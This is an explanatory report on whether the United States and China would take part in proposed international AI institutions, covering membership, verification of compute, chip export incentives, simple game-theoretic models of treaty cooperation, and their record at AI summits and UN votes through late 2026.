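# Whether the United States and China Would Both Take Part in International AI Institutions

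## The four proposed institutions and the question of who joins

International AI institutions are organisations through which states jointly study artificial intelligence, set rules for it, or build and share it. A few exist already. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, publishes principles for AI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs the AI for Good programme. Researchers and officials have also proposed more ambitious bodies for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of these proposals borrow from an older institution, such as the UN's climate panel or the agency that inspects nuclear plants.

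The United States and China lead the world in frontier AI, and they are rivals. Each proposed institution therefore raises the questions of whether both governments would take part and whether it would be worth having if only one did. The answers may differ between institutions, because a government gives up little by sending scientists to a panel but could give up a great deal by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

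*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four institutions that the world might build. It appeared in July 2023, about four months before the first international AI summit. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and seven at universities and research institutes in the United States, Canada and Britain. None gave a Chinese affiliation. The paper first identified eight tasks that someone may need to carry out above the national level, then sorted them into institutions.

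| Function | Model that would perform it | Existing efforts listed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | AI Safety Project | None |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, ITU |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
| Distribute AI and enable access to it | Frontier AI Collaborative | None |
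| Set safety norms and standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | The standards bodies ISO and IEC |
| Support states in applying standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | None |
| Control inputs such as chips, data and models | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Semiconductor export controls |

Ho and colleagues do not argue that this grouping is the best one. Existing organisations could take on some of the roles, and one body could take on several. They think a Commission and a Safety Project would be an obvious pair to combine.

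The export controls in the bottom row of the table are American, Japanese and Dutch rules that stop companies from selling certain AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The only existing effort to control inputs was therefore a measure that one of the two leading AI powers and its allies had taken against the other. The body of the paper mentions China only in this context. It does not directly address whether the United States and China would join the same organisation, so readers have to infer that from its general discussion of membership.

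### What each model would do, and whom it would admit

The Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to assess the evidence on advanced AI and set out where they agree. It would be based mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For the IPCC's latest assessment, in 2023, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues would ideally like the commission's decision-making bodies to have broad geographic representation and its working groups to consist mostly of scientists.

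The authors worry that the Commission could become politicized. If it copied the IPCC, member states would nominate the experts, but there would be no mature discipline like climate science to shield those experts from political interests. Broad representation may therefore make a meaningful consensus harder to reach, and the authors suggest that less formal advisory panels might suit the pace of the technology better. At the IPCC, state representatives and scientists approve key documents line by line and by consensus, though any amendment must agree with the underlying scientific report. If Chinese and American delegates took part in a similar process, either government would find the result harder to dismiss afterwards, but either could also hold up a sentence it disliked.

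The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. Precedents include the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering; ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Monitoring could be as light as the self-reporting that states do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and the FATF go further and review whether a country has adopted the right regulations, and sometimes whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive version, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities. The authors expect that more intrusive monitoring will be harder to agree on.

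The Governance Organization is the only one of the four models for which Ho and colleagues list "incentivizing participation" as a key challenge. A standards body achieves nothing unless states adopt its standards or let it monitor them. They also marked which of the eight functions would help to manage geopolitical risk, roughly the danger that competition between states discourages them from regulating AI properly. They gave an unqualified yes only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. Both belong to the Governance Organization, so the functions that would help most with rivalry need the rivals' consent, unless one side imposes them, as with the chip controls.

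Ho and colleagues leave open who should belong. They say it may be important for the rules to reach every country, particularly those with frontier AI firms, but that urgent risks may call for a smaller group at first, made up of either frontier AI states or aligned states with relevant expertise. Only the first kind of group would include China, which is a frontier AI state but is not aligned with Washington. The second kind is a governance club, in which like-minded states set rules among themselves and may admit others later. Ho and colleagues grant that clubs make decisions easier but warn that they may make it harder to enlist other countries afterwards.

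A footnote in the paper discusses verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. It describes adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides as "highly difficult", but it also gives some reason for hope, since the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, and a regime for smaller rivalries may be feasible.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a public-private partnership that develops advanced AI, or acquires it from companies, and gives its members access. It is modeled on Gavi, which pools public and private money for vaccines; the Global Fund, which does the same to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. One purpose is to serve societies that commercial developers neglect. A more speculative purpose is to offer access to safe technology as a reward for joining a governance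 regime.

The Collaborative has the opposite membership problem, because it might have to keep some states out. Ho and colleagues say it may be necessary to exclude states likely to want AI for non-peaceful ends, or to admit only those that have already accepted a governance regime. A strict test of peaceful use could exclude both the United States and China, since both have military AI programmes. The Collaborative might still work without them. Ho and colleagues also imagine it as a neutral coalition with enough technology of its own to make a race between states less destabilising, and third countries could fill that role if a frontier developer agreed to supply them. The United States and China would also gain the least from shared access to frontier AI, because they can build their own.

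The AI Safety Project would be a large joint effort in technical safety research, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN and the fusion experiment ITER. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and access to models through agreements with the leading developers. Because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, Ho and colleagues expect the leadership to come from "frontier risk-conscious actors like the US and UK governments", together with AI companies and civil society groups. In the long run they want broad membership, so that developers everywhere recognise the research and use it.

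But the paper also suggests restricting membership for security. A researcher with access to a model might copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or learn enough to rebuild it. Restricting membership conflicts with the aim of wide participation, and China is the obvious hard case for a project under American leadership. The paper contains part of an answer. Researchers can design safety tests for a model, or probe it for failures, with the kind of restricted access that customers get. Studying a model's inner mechanisms requires the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive systems. A project could open the testing to many states and limit the work on inner mechanisms to a few.

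### Why these two countries matter most

Only a few countries do much to develop AI, and the United States and China are far ahead of the others, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In a chart from Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power, or compute, used to train frontier models. The chart covers only the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models, with data up to August 2026.

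Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips. The prominent designs come from the American firms Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Nvidia's chips alone provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

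Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives about the same ratio, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one. The Chinese figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million high-end chips (in units of Nvidia's H100) were smuggled into China through 2025, and the middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had. This uncertainty also matters for verification, because outsiders do not know, to within a factor of five, how many smuggled chips there are to inspect.

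The two countries are much closer in the capability of their models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index of general capability and found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, at a level that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

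The 93-day gap is only the current figure. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The gap also depends on the measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by six to seven months on tests of hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Freedom Frequency's essay puts the American labs' overall lead at six to nine months. All of these figures may understate the American lead if the companies' unreleased models are further ahead, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

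A lag of three to nine months is short by the standards of an international organisation. If a Governance Organization had only the United States and its allies as members, its rules would bind the most advanced developers, but Chinese firms would keep publishing models not far behind, which anyone in the world could download and run. An organization that included China but not the United States would not cover the strongest systems or most of the hardware.

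### What taking part can mean

"Joining" is too coarse a word for what governments actually do. At least six separate acts hide behind it:

- attending, which means sending a delegation to a meeting;
- endorsement, or agreeing to a text that does not bind the state in law, such as a summit declaration;
- membership, the formal entry into an organisation with the duties that its founding agreement lays down;
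- contributing money, experts or access to models;
- accepting monitoring by the organisation or by other states;
- complying, that is, changing what the government and its companies do.

States do not have to take these steps in order, even though each looks harder than the one before. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries that are not full members of the FATF adopt its standards anyway because they see those standards as in their own interest. A government can also sign a declaration without changing anything it does.

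Each of the four models requires a different kind of participation. A Commission could do much of its work if both countries sent good experts and let them speak freely, whatever either government then did with the findings. A Governance Organization depends on compliance. It could fail even if both countries joined, or partly succeed with only one as a member if the other quietly copied its standards. A Collaborative needs money and technology, though not necessarily from both countries. The Safety Project needs access to frontier models, and a government's consent may not be enough to secure it, because private companies own most of those models and would also have to agree.

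## What theory and precedent say about institutions without one of the two

A common view is that shared science can go on without one of the two powers, but limits on development cannot. This is roughly right, though both claims need qualifying. An expert panel or a research project produces something useful with whoever takes part, whereas a limit that binds only one competitor lets the other overtake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because every side gains when a method for keeping AI systems under control spreads. The United States had a similar reason during the Cold War to share information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

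### What each institution would lose

A Commission on Frontier AI could write its reports even if the United States or China stayed out, but the information it lacked would depend on which one was absent. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so experts anywhere can test those models without Beijing's permission. The strongest American models are closed, so without Washington's participation the Commission would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to disclose.

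Persuading a government that has rejected the Commission is much harder. That government would have had no hand in choosing the experts or approving the text, and could dismiss both. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted the unprecedented international control of nuclear inspections because they already believed strongly in the danger. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and he did not need a panel of experts to convince him. Finke also notes that leading AI figures from both the United States and China signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk from AI alongside that of nuclear war. No treaty followed. Agreement among scientists evidently does not persuade governments, and a Commission that one government had rejected would start from a weaker position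 still. It might at least reach that country's researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing forums as a first step, which does not require Beijing to join anything.

An AI Safety Project depends more on people and models than on governments signing on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that academic ties have outlasted political ones, with China overtaking Britain in 2017 as the largest collaborator with American researchers and remaining so since. But most AI safety research comes from Americans working without foreign co-authors, so a Project would lose more expertise without the United States than without China.

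Open weights also help the Safety Project. If American companies denied it access to their models, it could study open Chinese models only a few months behind theirs, which may be recent enough for research on a model's inner mechanisms. The Project could therefore work without the leading models, but it would have trouble with dangers that appear first in the newest ones, and would tend to find problems after the leading developers had already encountered them.

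The Frontier AI Collaborative may lose least if one of the two countries stays out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, even treats China's absence as a requirement. A joint US–China project to build frontier AI is "neither feasible nor desirable", Belfield argues, because the technology has many military uses and the risk of espionage is high. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station could include adversaries because their work had few military uses. Belfield instead proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and Western companies.

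The absence of either country would hurt the Governance Organization most. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader that stops advancing while a follower six months behind carries on. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at the start it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and it has fewer of them left to draw on as the gap closes. Gan presents these figures as assumptions of a scenario, not as estimates of the real countries. Still, they show that a leader can restrain itself alone for a while without losing its lead, but that doing so can be dangerous. In the same scenario, some domestic safety rules reduce the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late on, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

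If only the follower restrains itself, the leader gains a longer lead and more time to be careful, but nothing obliges it to use the time that way.

### A worked example

A simple game with invented numbers shows why limits on development are so hard to agree on. Suppose that a power that limits its AI development loses 5 in growth and advantage, but that its restraint is worth 3 to each power, because an AI catastrophe would hurt both. If both limit development, each gets 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, it gets 3 − 5 = −2 and the other gets 3.

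| What the two powers do | Payoffs without a penalty | Payoffs if a member can impose a loss of 3 on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Both join and restrain | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Only one joins and restrains | −2 for the member, 3 for the outsider | −2 for the member, 0 for the outsider |
| Neither joins | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Without a penalty, each power does better by staying out, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 1 if the other joins, and 0 instead of −2 if the other stays out. Both therefore stay out and get 0, although each would get 1 if both joined. The fear behind this reasoning has already affected policy in both countries. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), lobbyists in Washington turned back a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. The paper also reports that Beijing retreated from stricter proposals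 amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

With the penalty, a government does better by joining if the other joins (1 against 0), but still does better by staying out if the other stays out (0 against −2). The game now has two stable outcomes, either both join or neither does, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects of the other. A government that thinks the other will join with probability *q* expects a payoff of *q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 2, from joining and 0 from staying out, so it should join only if *q* is at least 2/3.

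Treaty drafters can easily remedy this problem by writing that the agreement takes effect only once both powers have ratified it. Neither government then risks restraining itself alone, because one that ratifies gets 1 if the other does too and 0 if not. In this example, the clause would bring both powers in without any penalty if each trusted the other to comply afterwards.

But a member can cheat. Suppose that one of two members secretly continues development, and that the other catches and punishes it with probability *p*. Cheating yields 3, but a punished member loses 3, so the average is 3 − 3*p*. Complying yields 1, so *p* must be at least 2/3 for complying to be worthwhile. With an even chance of detection, cheating yields 1.5 and the agreement fails. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker inspection. If the loss were 6, a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough, but if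 it were below 2, even certain detection would not deter cheating. False accusations raise the *p* required. With the original loss of 3, an honest member who ran a 10% risk of punishment would get only 0.7 from complying, and *p* would have to be about 0.77.

A government that foresees all this will refuse to join this kind of institution until it has seen the inspection arrangements, because it gets −2 if it is honest and the other side cheats.

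This example is greatly simplified, since its powers are equal, agree about the danger and choose only once. Real governments can retaliate later, which helps cooperation, but they disagree about the risk and do not fully control their companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers unequal powers. A leading state will refuse a treaty if it is likely enough to win the race, values winning enough and thinks catastrophe unlikely enough. Yet under plausible assumptions, even a state with an 80% chance of winning may do better to join, and the laggard could offer concessions if the leader would otherwise lose by joining.

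Gan adds time and the cost of inspection to the simple game. In Gan's model, a pause can hold only while each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it must spend on the inspections needed to deter cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 at month 24. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.89, and deterrence then costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for a US–China agreement, has a five-year pause. In Gan's model, as in the simple game, both countries racing remains a stable outcome throughout.

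### Whether either power could check the other

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what happens when *p* is close to zero. It opened for signature in 1972 with no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, went on to run a vast secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add verification. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it to protect trade secrets, as Belfield recounts, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. AI companies also have trade secrets, and the United States has more of these companies than any other country, so resistance to inspectors may not come mainly from China.

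Nuclear inspection developed slowly. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors. The model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its soil for much of the Cold War, so the first arms control agreements with Washington relied on satellites, seismographs and spying, which each side could use without the other's permission.

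Frontier AI training requires huge buildings and a great deal of electricity, which helps inspectors. Belfield describes a proposal for remote checks in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be running an undeclared training job, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. Ho and colleagues also hope automated monitoring could allow close inspection without exposing secrets, although they expect it to require a negotiated regime.

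Nobody yet knows what value of *p* such methods would achieve between these two countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats detection as possible for a facility with the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but that figure rests on a single analysis, and researchers have studied active concealment too little. The middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would fill 66 such facilities. The example above also depends on how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and on what should follow when one catches the other, and the paper covers neither.

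*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before. That is a good reason to develop the methods early. The methods still need political will, since some work only if the inspected state consents.

### Penalties and rewards for joining

Ho and colleagues draw on two existing bodies that put pressure on countries, one through finance and the other through market access. The FATF, set up by the G7 in 1989, publicly names countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. In aviation, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. An AI body could do something similar if its members refused to import AI products from uncertified countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a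 version in which states must restrict AI trade with uncertified states to keep their own certificates, which gives them a reason to enforce the penalty.

These methods should work fairly well on third countries but are much weaker against a power with a large home market and its own AI industry. An import ban also can't keep out open-weight models, though it could still hurt companies that sell AI as a paid service. The pressure would have to work on Washington too. Belfield considers whether American allies could withhold what an American project needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese manufacturing, but doubts the threat is credible, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

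Access to chips is the strongest incentive, at least in theory. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states outside IAEA safeguards. Under the chip agreement, only states that an international AI agency had found compliant could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Many of the steps in making those chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cannot get around a ban by stockpiling them. Belfield judged in 2024 that a Chinese chip supply chain was "years if not decades away".

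Events in 2026 provide mixed evidence for this idea. In January Washington began to allow case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and it later approved ten Chinese buyers. Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports, and around 600,000 H200s were left sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, and did not explain why. Bernstein, an investment firm cited in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei at around 50%.

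Yet China is short of chips. Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If Huawei had to use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese companies have also looked for American computing power abroad, and according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), Washington tightened its rules in November to stop them from using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

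Chinese companies want the chips, but their government has been willing to go without many of them to avoid depending on a supply that Washington could cut off. An offer of chips that required China to accept inspectors would have to be more attractive than the sales Beijing has already limited. It might be if it included Nvidia's newest chips, since the H200 belongs to an older generation. The offer would also have to depend on China joining, because export controls that apply whether or not it joins give it no reason to do so.

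Proposals to reward China with chips for joining an agreement tend to overlook that more chips would make China a closer rival. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The reward could therefore make the agreement harder to police, unless inspectors could keep track of the chips supplied.

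### A club first, or both from the start

A governance club can move quickly because its members already trust one another and want similar rules. Belfield thinks an AI agency that includes American allies but not China is more likely, given the hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger over the chip controls, and Western fear of spying. Such a club could still publish risk assessments or share some of its evidence with China. Its members would have working standards and trained inspectors by the time China showed interest.

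Two of the precedents are encouraging because the missing power eventually joined. The FATF began as a group of rich countries, and China joined in 2007, 18 years later. ICAO started work in 1947 without the Soviet Union, which joined only in 1970. Both countries had a practical reason to join. China wanted to do business with the members' banks, and the Soviet Union wanted to fly to their airports. Neither was asked to give up a weapon or a strategic lead.

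The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 operated without China for 24 years, but it included both superpowers from the beginning. China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as discriminatory and joined only in 1992. Joining required little of China, because the treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested before 1967, and China kept its weapons. The equivalent for AI would be a regime that included the United States and China but not a middle power, so the treaty offers no support for an institution with only one of the two leaders.

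Another drawback of clubs is that countries left out can form their own. At the UN, AI resolutions from the United States and China led to two separate Groups of Friends, one led by the United States and Morocco, with around 70 countries, and the other by China and Zambia, with around 80, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China has since launched WAICO, an organisation based in Shanghai. Once a rival body has its own staff, members and standards, joining the first club means giving something up, so the club has to offer latecomers more.

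Inviting both powers from the start can fail too. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, with inspections and punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first, and it would not surrender its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the terms of the worked example, each side asked the other to risk the −2. An American proposal today that kept China in second place until inspectors were satisfied would invite the same response.

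Several recent proposals would start with the two rivals rather than with like-minded states or the whole world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose executive council would at first have only the United States and China as members, because an agreement with fewer parties is easier to adapt. *The Closing Window* (2026) imagines each of them bringing in its own allies. It warns that this will get harder as more countries learn to build advanced AI, and that a war between the two would make even basic diplomacy infeasible. Starting with the rivals is slower than forming a like-minded club and carries less legitimacy than a universal body. It is probably the best of the three approaches for limiting development, since restraint by these two governments matters most.

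Finke argues that governments will more readily sign a treaty between the NATO countries and China if it lets them leave when circumstances change, for instance if an outsider acquires enough chips to rival them. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. That is short for a treaty. An exit clause also does not settle every dispute about leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has one, but the UN still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal.

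## What the two governments have attended, signed and voted for

Since November 2023, the United States and China have had to choose which AI summits to attend, which declarations to endorse and how to vote at the UN. These choices are easier than deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which neither government has yet had to do. None of the texts in the table is legally binding on governments.

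| Event | Date | United States | China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, Britain | 1–2 November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | 21 March 2024 | Proposed it | Supported it | Consensus |
| Seoul summit | 21–22 May 2024 | Endorsed the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement | Endorsed neither | Plans to define thresholds for severe risks; separate commitments by 16 companies |
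| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building | 1 July 2024 | Joined the consensus | Proposed it | Consensus |
| Paris summit | 10–11 February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| General Assembly resolution creating the UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | Let it pass without a vote | Joined the consensus | Consensus |
| General Assembly vote on the panel's members | February 2026 | Voted against | Spoke in support of the panel's work | Approval by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
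| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declaration with voluntary initiatives |
| First Global Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | Sent a White House adviser | Sent its Geneva ambassador | Discussion |
| Second Committee vote on a Russian draft | November 2026 | Voted against | Absent from press accounts | Approval by 79 to 57; the full Assembly was to consider it in December |

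### The summits

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. They promised to identify the risks together but left each country free to choose its own policy.

At the Seoul summit, China took no part in the leaders' session, where ten countries, most of them American allies, and the EU agreed a declaration. It attended the ministers' session the next day but did not endorse the statement agreed there. In that statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe, for instance because it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Yet the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 developers that promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release a model if they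 could not keep its severe risks within limits.

Seoul is the only occasion in the table when China is known to have withheld its endorsement, and the ministers' statement there was also the most specific about dangerous models. China may be wary of anything resembling a limit on frontier AI, or it may not have wanted to sign up to a process that had begun without it the day before.

In Paris, the two governments reversed their earlier positions. China endorsed a statement whose priorities included narrowing the digital divide, avoiding market concentration and coordinating international governance. The United States, where Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, did not. Trump's technology adviser Kratsios (2026) later said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the Paris meeting to move the conversation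 "from safety to opportunity". Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also declined to sign, but it complained that the text was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security, so refusing to sign a declaration does not always mean opposing international rules.

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations adopted it at first. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives a slightly higher figure, which includes all the G7 countries.

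The new text was easier for Washington to accept. The version that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published groups cooperation under seven pillars, or "chakras", none of which is governance. Millennium Post's *AI for All* lists them as human capital, social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The signatories would seek a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and they only took note of the initiatives the summit had produced. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

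The United States still opposed global governance of AI. The day before the declaration appeared, Kratsios told the same summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States could hold that view and still endorse the declaration because it did not set up any form of governance.

### The General Assembly

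In 2024 the United States and China each allowed the other's AI resolution to pass in the UN General Assembly. The US resolution, on safe AI that also serves development, passed in March without a vote, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. A reposted China News Service report, 王 (2026), *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, lists China among more than 120 states that co-sponsored or supported it. The Chinese resolution, which passed by consensus in July, was on capacity-building, meaning helping developing countries acquire the skills and infrastructure they need to use AI.

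Consensus at the UN means only that no member asks for a vote. In August 2025 the General Assembly used it to create two bodies that governments had promised a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research, and is the nearest thing yet to a Commission on Frontier AI with worldwide membership. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The United States could easily have forced a vote. On the same day, it demanded one on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

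Four weeks later Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI before the Security Council. The next day the United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the absence and says the American government could have treated the Dialogue as an easy diplomatic gesture but chose not to.

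The United States broke openly with the majority in February 2026, when the Secretary-General's list of panel members reached the General Assembly. It asked for a recorded vote and voted against the list, joined only by Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert on the Panel, though it supported the Panel itself. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate calling the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

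China's delegate asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Two of the 40 members are Chinese, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). One heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and the other is a cloud-computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. All members serve in a personal capacity, so the two Chinese members' participation does not commit Beijing to the findings.

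The Panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July despite American opposition. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the Panel warned that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months, while reliable means of controlling them lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

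The Panel presented that report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue, which the United States attended. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House technology office, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke about bridging AI divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The United States was therefore willing to attend, at working level, a forum it had called an overreach five months earlier.

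Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A meeting in which all 193 member states set the agenda is therefore likely to spend much of its time on capacity-building, the subject China prefers, rather than on frontier AI risks.

### The Russian draft

In November 2026, by contrast, many other countries voted the same way as the United States. The vote was on a resolution Russia proposed in the Second Committee, where all UN members debate economic questions. The resolution expressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue and affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI. It also covered technology transfer and "digital sovereignty", according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by a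 Russian legal news agency. Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, names the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42 abstentions, as does РАПСИ, but the difference does not affect the result. The plenary was due to take up the draft in December.

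None of these accounts reports how China voted. China may have voted yes, which would fit what it has supported before, but it was not a co-sponsor.

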